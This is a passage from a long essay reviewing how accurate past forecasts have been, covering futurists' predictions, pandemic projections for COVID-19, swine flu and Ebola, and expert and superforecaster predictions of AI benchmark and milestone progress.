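The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on a list of predictions, but the programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and found 7%. Luu also scored other people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu thinks Kurzweil's main mistake was to assume that exponential growth would continue, or even speed up, in nearly every field, and to round the evidence up to fit. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising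 by almost half a year every year, when the figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. From this he concluded that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year.

### Whether the dates were too early or too late

A forecast can also be right about an event but wrong about its date. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could verify 435 of them. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the error in its date was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

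In Mullins's sample, forecasts from statistical trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from expert opinion only 16%. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their low success rate may reflect hard or vague questions in that report rather than poor expert judgment. Mullins concluded that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. But her test could only have shown that a method did worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that it did better.

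Her most relevant finding is that forecasters set dates too early about as often as too late. But she could calculate a timing error only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in the analysis whose events had a known date. A forecast of household robots by 1990, for example, would be excluded until the robots appeared. The calculation therefore leaves out many of the most overoptimistic forecasts, and the forecasts as a whole probably leaned toward dates that were too early.

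The length of a forecast made little difference to its success rate: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. But the allowed error grew with the length. A 30-year forecast could be nine years off and still count as a success, so similar success rates can hide much larger errors. An earlier study by the same group, which covered only technology, found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Kurzweil's 1999 predictions also did worse at longer range. According to Karnofsky, those about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, while those about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right.

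Muehlhauser, whose employer had commissioned Mullins's study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it. He objected that it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Under that rule, the 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 counts as a success because the world passed that number two or three years later. A demographer would more naturally say the forecast was about 3% too high.

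### Costs, bombs and borders

Forecasts of quantities can err in both directions, so they show more fairly whether forecasters tend to expect too much change or too little. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others came from simple models that assume costs will keep falling as they had over time or as production grew. The models did better overall, but both kinds of forecast underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. This is the opposite of Strauss's error, and extending the past trend was not enough to avoid it. The researchers think new policies and markets had changed the energy sector itself.

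Political forecasts allow a more direct comparison. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that for almost twenty years Tetlock asked experts to divide their confidence among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts could therefore overestimate the probability of either change or the status quo. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, reports in its summary of Tetlock's 2005 book that they overestimated change.

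Later results complicate this. Tetlock had also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to forecast events up to 25 years away, and he could not score all the answers until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the forecasters overestimated how many countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and underestimated how many borders would change, although the border underestimate was statistically clear only at five years. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions resolved as a change.

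Nuclear specialists overestimated the dangers they studied less than everyone else did, though the researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate them. When nuclear specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Border specialists had no such advantage. All these figures are rough, because the forecasters answered in steps of 10% and were told to round very small chances down to zero.

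The same study suggests how the direction of error could change with the forecast horizon. If a risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25, because the chance of avoiding the event in all five five-year periods is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk implies. A forecaster who does this can overestimate the chance of a change in the next few years and still underestimate it over a generation.

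The direction of error varies by field and question type. Lists of hoped-for inventions predicted too much change, forecasts of energy costs predicted too little, and political forecasts erred in both directions. The effect of the forecast horizon is less certain, since no study here compares the same technology forecasts at several horizons. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests one way to reconcile these results, which is that respectable opinion greatly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but set the dates too early. This is its author's impression from reading many old predictions, without a systematic survey, but it would explain why samples of futurists' predictions contain so many false alarms.

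### Muehlhauser and Karnofsky

Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past technology forecasts, while Karnofsky, who worked at the same organization and looked at many of the same studies, thinks their record looks "fine". Two of three novelists were right about half the time even with casual guesses, and Karnofsky expects people who spend months weighing arguments to do better.

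The significance of these scores depends largely on how hard the predictions were. Getting half of Asimov's claims right was a remarkable feat if each had a 5% chance given what was known in 1964, but unremarkable if each had a 50% chance. Arb's scorers rated difficulty, but they already knew the outcomes, and hindsight could easily have made the successes look easier than they were. Generous readings of vague predictions would instead overstate the writers' accuracy. Nobody polled educated people in 1964 on the same claims, so it's hard to see how either side could settle how hard they were.

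Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also had different purposes. Muehlhauser wanted to know how far a grantmaker could rely on long-range forecasts and which methods worked best. Karnofsky was replying to people who dismiss arguments about the long-run effects of AI because they think all such prediction is hopeless. His reply requires only a modest hit rate, because a forecast with a fair chance of being right deserves attention when the stakes are high enough. The record supports such a rate, but Asimov's success rate does not establish how likely anyone else's forecast is to be right.

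The two disagree less about Kahn and Wiener than they seem to. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but distinguishes this from having nothing useful to say. If Kahn and Wiener had given each of their hundred innovations a 45% chance, their calibration would have been excellent.

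## Expert forecasts in pandemics

Expert forecasts are easier to score for epidemics than for inventions, because experts often give them as numbers and the outcome is usually known within months. Experts expected too few COVID-19 cases in March 2020, but too many deaths from swine flu in 2009 and from Ebola in 2014.

### COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports on 13 weekly surveys of infectious disease modelers, run between February and May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. For most of the early questions, each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest value. The researchers turned each expert's three values into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions with equal weights.

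On March 16 and 17, 18 experts forecast how many US cases the authorities would have reported by each of the next two Sundays. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, pandemic, compare the group's ranges with what happened:

| Date | 80% interval for reported cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| March 22 | 7,061–24,180 | 33,404 |
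| March 29 | 10,500–81,500 | 139,061 |

The count for March 29 was above the largest value given by 15 of the 18 experts.

Part of the error came from the increase in testing. According to the political blog Hot Air (2020), the United States was running 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day on March 17 and about 100,000 a day by March 29. More tests find more cases even if the virus spreads no faster, so a modeler could have predicted the epidemic correctly but still been wrong about the number of reported cases.

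But the modelers were wrong about the epidemic too. In surveys from March 2 onward, they estimated that testing had found between 6% and 16% of infections. Some models fitted a year later put the share as low as 0.1%. The modelers' estimates of total infections in early March were 100 to 1,000 times lower than most estimates from the later models, and the computer models of the time did no better. The shortage of tests had hidden the epidemic's size from forecasters. When an epidemic grows rapidly, small errors in its estimated growth rate also lead to large errors in forecasts. In two weeks, an epidemic that doubles every four days grows 11-fold, while one that doubles every three days grows 25-fold.

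The same panel did much better on deaths. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the experts put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year at 66%, and the chance of more than 250,000 at about 45%. The total was about 337,000, which fell within the group's interval in all five surveys where McAndrew and Reich asked about deaths. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

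The experts did better on deaths partly because they gave much wider ranges, which were more likely to include the actual number. The top of their interval for cases on March 22 was only 3.4 times the bottom, while their March range for deaths ran from 6,000 to over a million. The 45% is more impressive, because 250,000 deaths is about seven times what seasonal flu kills in an average year, and anyone who expected an ordinary bad winter would have given it almost no chance. So these experts do not seem to have had normalcy bias about the year as a whole, though they badly underestimated the following week's cases. Perhaps they started from the latest count when forecasting next week's cases, but had to consider how far the virus could spread when forecasting the year's deaths.

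Averaging the experts' forecasts also helped. The group's 90% intervals for the coming Sunday's cases contained the count in all 13 surveys, including the one for March 22 that the 80% interval missed. A 90% interval can extend much higher than an 80% interval when one or two experts give much higher figures than the rest. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the 90% intervals were too wide, but well-calibrated ones would contain the count 13 times out of 13 about a quarter of the time if the weeks were independent. Individual experts did far worse. In each of the first five surveys, the median expert's case forecast scored worse than that of an imaginary "unskilled forecaster", who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel had named. Most experts were too sure of their own figure, but their figures differed enough to make the group's range wide enough.

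The group's median forecast of cases was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys and 2.5% too high in the other nine. The researchers note that accuracy improved after they began sending experts weekly feedback on March 9. But the improvement is smaller than it looks, because the later average includes the March 16 forecast, which was far too low, so other forecasts must have been too high to offset it.

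### What British experts and the public expected

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the UK public four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year. For each, participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Public's median guess | Experts' ranges that contained it | Public's ranges that contained it |
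|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

Skill with numbers explains only a little of the gap. Among the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, 10% to 27% of their ranges contained the answer, depending on the question.

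The public thought the virus was several times deadlier than it was but expected it to infect very few people, so neither complacency nor panic alone describes their answers. The experts knew roughly how deadly it was, but most expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred.

The researchers recruited their experts through social media, and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians. They also asked for the best guess before the range, which tends to make ranges too narrow. The outcomes for infections and fatality rates are themselves estimates from a model, and only the death toll is close to a direct count.

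Doctors and nurses had been even more optimistic a few weeks earlier. Cheese and Coulton (2021), in *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 823 people in the UK between March 18 and 20, just before the first lockdown. About 53% of the 99 doctors and nurses expected fewer than 10,000 UK deaths in total, as did about 62% of everyone else. By early November the country had reported more than 47,000. Two days before the survey began, Imperial College London had released a report estimating around 250,000 deaths even if the government took steps to slow the virus. The survey spread by WhatsApp and email, and nearly three quarters of respondents were under 40, so the sample does not represent the whole country. But respondents to a German survey from the same month were similarly optimistic, and deaths passed their median forecast for the whole year after 16 days.

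### Public statements that urged calm

On February 1, 2020, an opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) attributed fear of the new virus to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily similar ones come to mind. On this account, the new disease frightened people because Ebola and Zika had been frightening.

Later that month, Sunstein's column in Bloomberg Opinion blamed public fear on probability neglect. He wrote that most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much about catching the virus, even if they were traveling to Italy. He thought the risk in a typical city was much lower than that of flu or strep throat, and that fear would do more economic damage than the actual risk warranted.

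Sunstein was probably right about an average person's risk that week. But the risk of flu is fairly steady from year to year, while the risk from a new virus can double every few days. If one person in a million has it and the number doubles every four days, about one in a thousand has it 40 days later. Sunstein judged the risk by its current level when it was growing very fast, as Stoll had done with the internet.

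A month later Sunstein supported expensive precautions. He was still comparing costs with benefits, but he had new numbers. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam at the University of Chicago had just estimated that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million US deaths over seven months. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, that would be worth $17 trillion, or over $8 trillion after adjusting for the age of the people saved. The new evidence was substantial, so his large and rapid change of mind need not have been an overcorrection. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?*, an article published that June, argues that Sunstein had never been justified in applying the idea of probability neglect to COVID-19.

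The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis made the most detailed case for doubt. Ioannidis (2020), in *A fiasco in the making?*, first published on March 17, argued that governments were taking drastic steps without knowing how many people had the virus. He started with the cruise ship Diamond Princess, the one place where doctors had tested a whole closed population. Seven of about 700 infected people had died, or 1%. Most passengers were elderly, so he adjusted for the ages of Americans and got 0.125%. Because seven deaths are very little to go on, he widened this to a range of 0.05% to 1%. He then took 0.3% as a mid-range guess and assumed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus:

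330 million × 1% × 0.3% ≈ 10,000 deaths

Ioannidis also described a pessimistic scenario, which he said he did not "espouse", in which 60% of the world caught the virus and 1% of those infected died. In the United States those rates would mean about 2 million deaths, 200 times his lower estimate. The fatality rate accounts for a factor of only about 3 in that difference, and the share of people infected accounts for the other factor of 60. Ioannidis had studied the fatality rate carefully, but the essay gives no evidence for the lower estimate's assumption that 1% of people would be infected.

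Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* quotes John Ioannidis's later defense that he had described two extreme scenarios and had not made a prediction. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* (2020) defends him similarly and adds that critics ignored his main request, which was to test random samples of the population. The magazine's editors later noted that the article's two authors had failed to disclose past work with him. Ioannidis was right to ask for random testing, which would have revealed the infections that the US modelers were missing. But he built the low scenario from a "mid-range guess" and disowned the high one, so readers could reasonably take the low one as his view.

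The defense also doesn't cover his April 9 "informed estimate" of fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season. The count passed 40,000 about ten days later. *Some forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, accepts that he had been careful to mention the limited data. It objects that the June article he and two colleagues published about the failure of COVID-19 forecasts left out his own.

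### False alarms about COVID-19, swine flu and Ebola

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, June 2020) mostly collects forecasts that were far too high. New York's governor had said that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on April 10 it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 people died. In 2009, British forecasts of swine flu deaths ranged from 3,100 to 65,000, and 457 people died. The article also mentions a few underestimates. One model's forecasts of intensive care beds for New York started out far too high but later became too low, as they did for New Jersey.

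The best-documented false alarm in public health came in 1976, when the United States prepared for a swine flu pandemic that never happened. Early that year a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that more than 200 others at the base had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. Officials halted it in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

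The next administration asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. In their 1978 report, *The Swine Flu Affair*, they found that the experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%. The experts did not give these numbers to the officials making the decision, who heard instead that there was a "strong possibility". Neustadt and Fineberg blamed overconfidence in theories based on little evidence, such as the idea that flu pandemics occur roughly every 11 years. They also thought the government had decided too much at once. It could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone. The virus appeared nowhere else all summer, but the plan included no point at which officials would take that into account.

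In 1976, experts put the chance of a swine flu pandemic at 2% to 20%. These estimates were hardly alarmist, and even a 2% chance can justify making a vaccine when a pandemic could kill tens of thousands. The episode may look like overcorrection, since vaccine had reached most Americans too late in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and health officials were determined to do better, but the experts' probabilities were more reasonable than the vaccination program that followed from them.

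In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. The two countries had reported about 19,000 by that date, so the projection for reported cases was almost 30 times too high. Other forecasters erred in the same direction. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the epidemic, in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Of seven forecasts presented as best cases, four were too high.

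### When a warning changes the outcome

The CDC's defenders reply that it was projecting what would happen if nobody stepped up the response and people in the two countries did not change their behavior. The same report projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January if 70% of patients were in treatment centers or other settings that stopped them from infecting others. The United States had already announced that it would send about 3,000 troops to help, so the condition for the 1.4 million projection was already false when the report came out.

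This is a good defense of the arithmetic, since nobody can check a forecast for a world that did not occur, but a weaker defense of how people used the number. Many headlines gave the 1.4 million figure without the condition. People were also never likely to carry on as before while thousands died around them. New cases in Liberia began to fall before most of the new treatment centers opened, partly because people had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

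*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that forecasts, behavior and epidemics develop together. A dire forecast frightens people into staying home, so the virus infects fewer of them than predicted. A reassuring forecast can make people less careful, which leads to more infections than predicted.

In the preparedness paradox, people act on a warning and prevent the harm, and the lack of harm then makes the warning look false. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug" in old software, and when little broke on January 1, 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

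A forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by giving three numbers. Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody acted and 40,000 if the government closed schools and offices, and that there is a 90% chance it will close them. The expected number of deaths is

0.1 × 500,000 + 0.9 × 40,000 = 86,000

A forecaster who publishes only the 500,000 figure may be right about it and still leave readers with the less likely of the two outcomes. Anyone who later compares that figure with the death toll will be testing a claim the forecaster never made.

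The paradox also gives forecasters a convenient excuse, because after almost any false alarm they can claim that precautions prevented the disaster. Timing can sometimes test that claim. In 1976 the virus had disappeared months before the first vaccination, so the vaccination program could not have stopped it.

For COVID-19 the answer is less clear. Imperial College's report estimated about 510,000 British deaths if nobody did anything and as few as 20,000 under the strictest measures. The UK imposed strict measures intermittently and had 75,346 deaths by the end of 2020. Ioannidis and colleagues object that no evidence supported a 25-fold reduction, since studies of US cities in the 1918 pandemic suggested that such measures cut total deaths by only 10% to 20%. This is a serious objection to the lower estimate, but it does not show that the higher one was too high, because people also changed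 their behavior on their own, and nobody can say precisely how many deaths that prevented.

A better test is to ask for forecasts under several conditions in advance, and then score the one whose condition comes true. McAndrew and Reich did this for three US states that were thinking about lifting restrictions:

| State | Forecast of daily cases if the state lifted restrictions | Forecast if it did not | What the researchers judged the state to have done | Error of the matching forecast | Error of the other forecast |
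|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 1,044 | 487 | Kept restrictions | 18% | 75% |
| Texas | 1,358 | 825 | Lifted them | 23% | 54% |
| Washington | 554 | 332 | Lifted them only in some counties | 5% | 76% |

The matching forecast was much closer in all three states, which suggests that the experts understood how restrictions affect the spread of the virus. Georgia is a doubtful case, though. The researchers classed it as keeping its restrictions because it extended a stay-at-home order for vulnerable people. But it had already let many businesses open, and Ioannidis and his coauthors count it as having reopened. If they are right, the experts' forecast for Georgia was 75% too high. Conditional forecasts need an exact definition, set beforehand, of what counts as meeting the condition.

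### Experts and models in a later Ebola outbreak

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of error in the same experts at the same time. The researchers interviewed 15 Ebola specialists, most of them from the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, during the last months of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each month, the specialists forecast how many cases several local health zones would report the following month. Each expert spread 20 chips, each worth 5% probability, over ranges such as 2–4 cases.

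The researchers compared these forecasts with two mathematical models that predicted new cases in a zone from recent cases there and in other zones. In one model, the virus could spread between any two zones, more easily if they were large and close together. In the other, it could spread only between neighboring zones.

Overall, the experts' average forecast had about the same Brier score as the models. No single expert was consistently better than the rest. The models did better at predicting which zones would have at least two cases. The experts did better in March 2020, when the outbreak had almost ended and no zone reported any cases. They also did better on zones outside the main list, which they could add if they thought them at risk.

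To measure bias, the researchers added up the probabilities an expert gave to all the zones for a given threshold. This total is the number of zones the expert expected to reach the threshold, and the researchers compared it with the number that did. Twelve of the 15 experts expected too many zones to have at least two cases and too few to have at least 20. The models had no consistent bias in either direction.

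The experts gave the zone of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases in December, but it had none. In January they gave Beni a 0% chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. The method may have contributed to that zero, because the experts used chips to express probabilities and no chip was small enough to show a 2% chance. Very few zones reached 20 cases during the study, so there is much less evidence for the underestimates than for the overestimates.

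Munday and colleagues suggest that the experts were cautious about where the virus might turn up but confident that responders would contain it quickly. Earlier in the outbreak, the virus had often reached a new zone, infected a few people and then died out. The experts seem to have expected more small clusters like those, and gave too little probability to a large one.

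## Forecasts of AI milestones compared with results

Forecasts about AI have also been wrong in both directions, but the usual direction has changed over time. For decades the famous ones were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The theorem took about as long or longer, depending on what counts as important. In 1965 Simon forecast that machines would soon do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

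### Robotaxis, radiologists and Go

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020, and when it started a small service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. By the end of 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in a handful of US cities. It has added more cities since, but humans still drive on nearly all car trips.

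Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software now helps read many scans, yet American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images and was wrong about the timing. His advice also assumed that software that could read scans would replace radiologists, although they do other work too.

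Both predictions are famous, which makes them a poor sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, lists Hinton's forecast as one of four misses out of five settled predictions, but the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, once argued that researchers' forecasts should be too early, perhaps by decades, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field. The group admitted that researchers might instead simply know more than other people.

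Experts can also predict milestones too late, and Go was an early example. After Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that a computer might take a hundred years to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Hut was right that Go has far too many possible moves for the kind of search that won at chess, but AlphaGo used neural networks to judge which moves and positions were promising, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of them.

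### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In 2023 Alexander checked their median dates for *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted six that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. The overdue milestones included folding laundry, telephone banking and the video game Angry Birds.

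This balanced result is partly due to Alexander scoring the forecasts in 2023. The researchers had also predicted that AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in 2051 and prove theorems worthy of a leading mathematics journal in 2066. Nobody could show in 2023 that those dates were wrong. AI has now done both, so the forecasts were about 25 and 40 years too late, much larger errors than any Alexander could count.

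Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, putting the same questions to about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median predicted date and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027.

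ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers may have misjudged the milestones that had already been reached because it is odd to be asked about something that has already happened, but that would not explain their errors on these five.

Alexander suggests that many respondents had no worked-out view and chose a distance into the future that sounded reasonable. Someone who always answers "six years" would be right in 2016 about an event that comes in 2022, but six years too late if asked again in 2022. The data partly support him, since the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later between the two surveys, half the shift expected if respondents always gave the same distance. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In 2016 the median date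 was 2061 when Grace asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 when she asked about the automation of every occupation.

A year after the second survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the change could have been an overcorrection. The 2047 forecast cannot be checked for years, but forecasts with nearer deadlines can show whether people who had just been surprised went on to expect too much.

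### Forecasting contests before and after ChatGPT

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid skilled forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One was MATH, a collection of high school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was 50%, which the forecasters had not expected until 2025. Forecasts for June 2023 were again too low, though by much less. On another benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, the forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

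The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were superforecasters, selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had put on four AI results that came about:

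| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The four results were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them, so each group made something closer to one large error than four. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

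Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so neither underestimated change in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, so their errors were smaller for climate technology and larger for AI. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This closely resembles the tradeoff in signal detection theory, where a stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

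People who already expected very fast progress did well on benchmarks in 2025. The newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts for that year from 421 readers, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
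|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
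| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the starting figures were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7%, so those forecasts required less foresight than they appear to in the table. The starting revenue was also old, but Epoch AI estimates that an up-to-date figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. The readers' revenue forecast was too low because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, and many of them had expected it to double or triple.

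Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can expect AI to do well on tests and still doubt that the tests measure much that matters.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, which collects forecasts from 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The first results suggest that many experts had not fully adjusted to the surprises of 2022 and 2023. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% at the end of 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*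 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what those leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July. These totals are approximate because companies count sales through partners differently. AI use at work also grew faster than most of the panel expected, reaching 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared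 with a typical forecast of 4%.

Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a reason to want this result, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also scored his own forecasts, and two of his five formal ones were much too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

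His rule about company leaders only just fits one well-known case. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, 18 months after the forecast. However, one AI company is hardly typical of the software industry.

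Superforecasters may not remain the group that expects the slowest AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

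All three groups were still cautious about the coming months. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

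### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest recent forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

The LEAP panel considered a similar question in August and September 2025, a few weeks after AI reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

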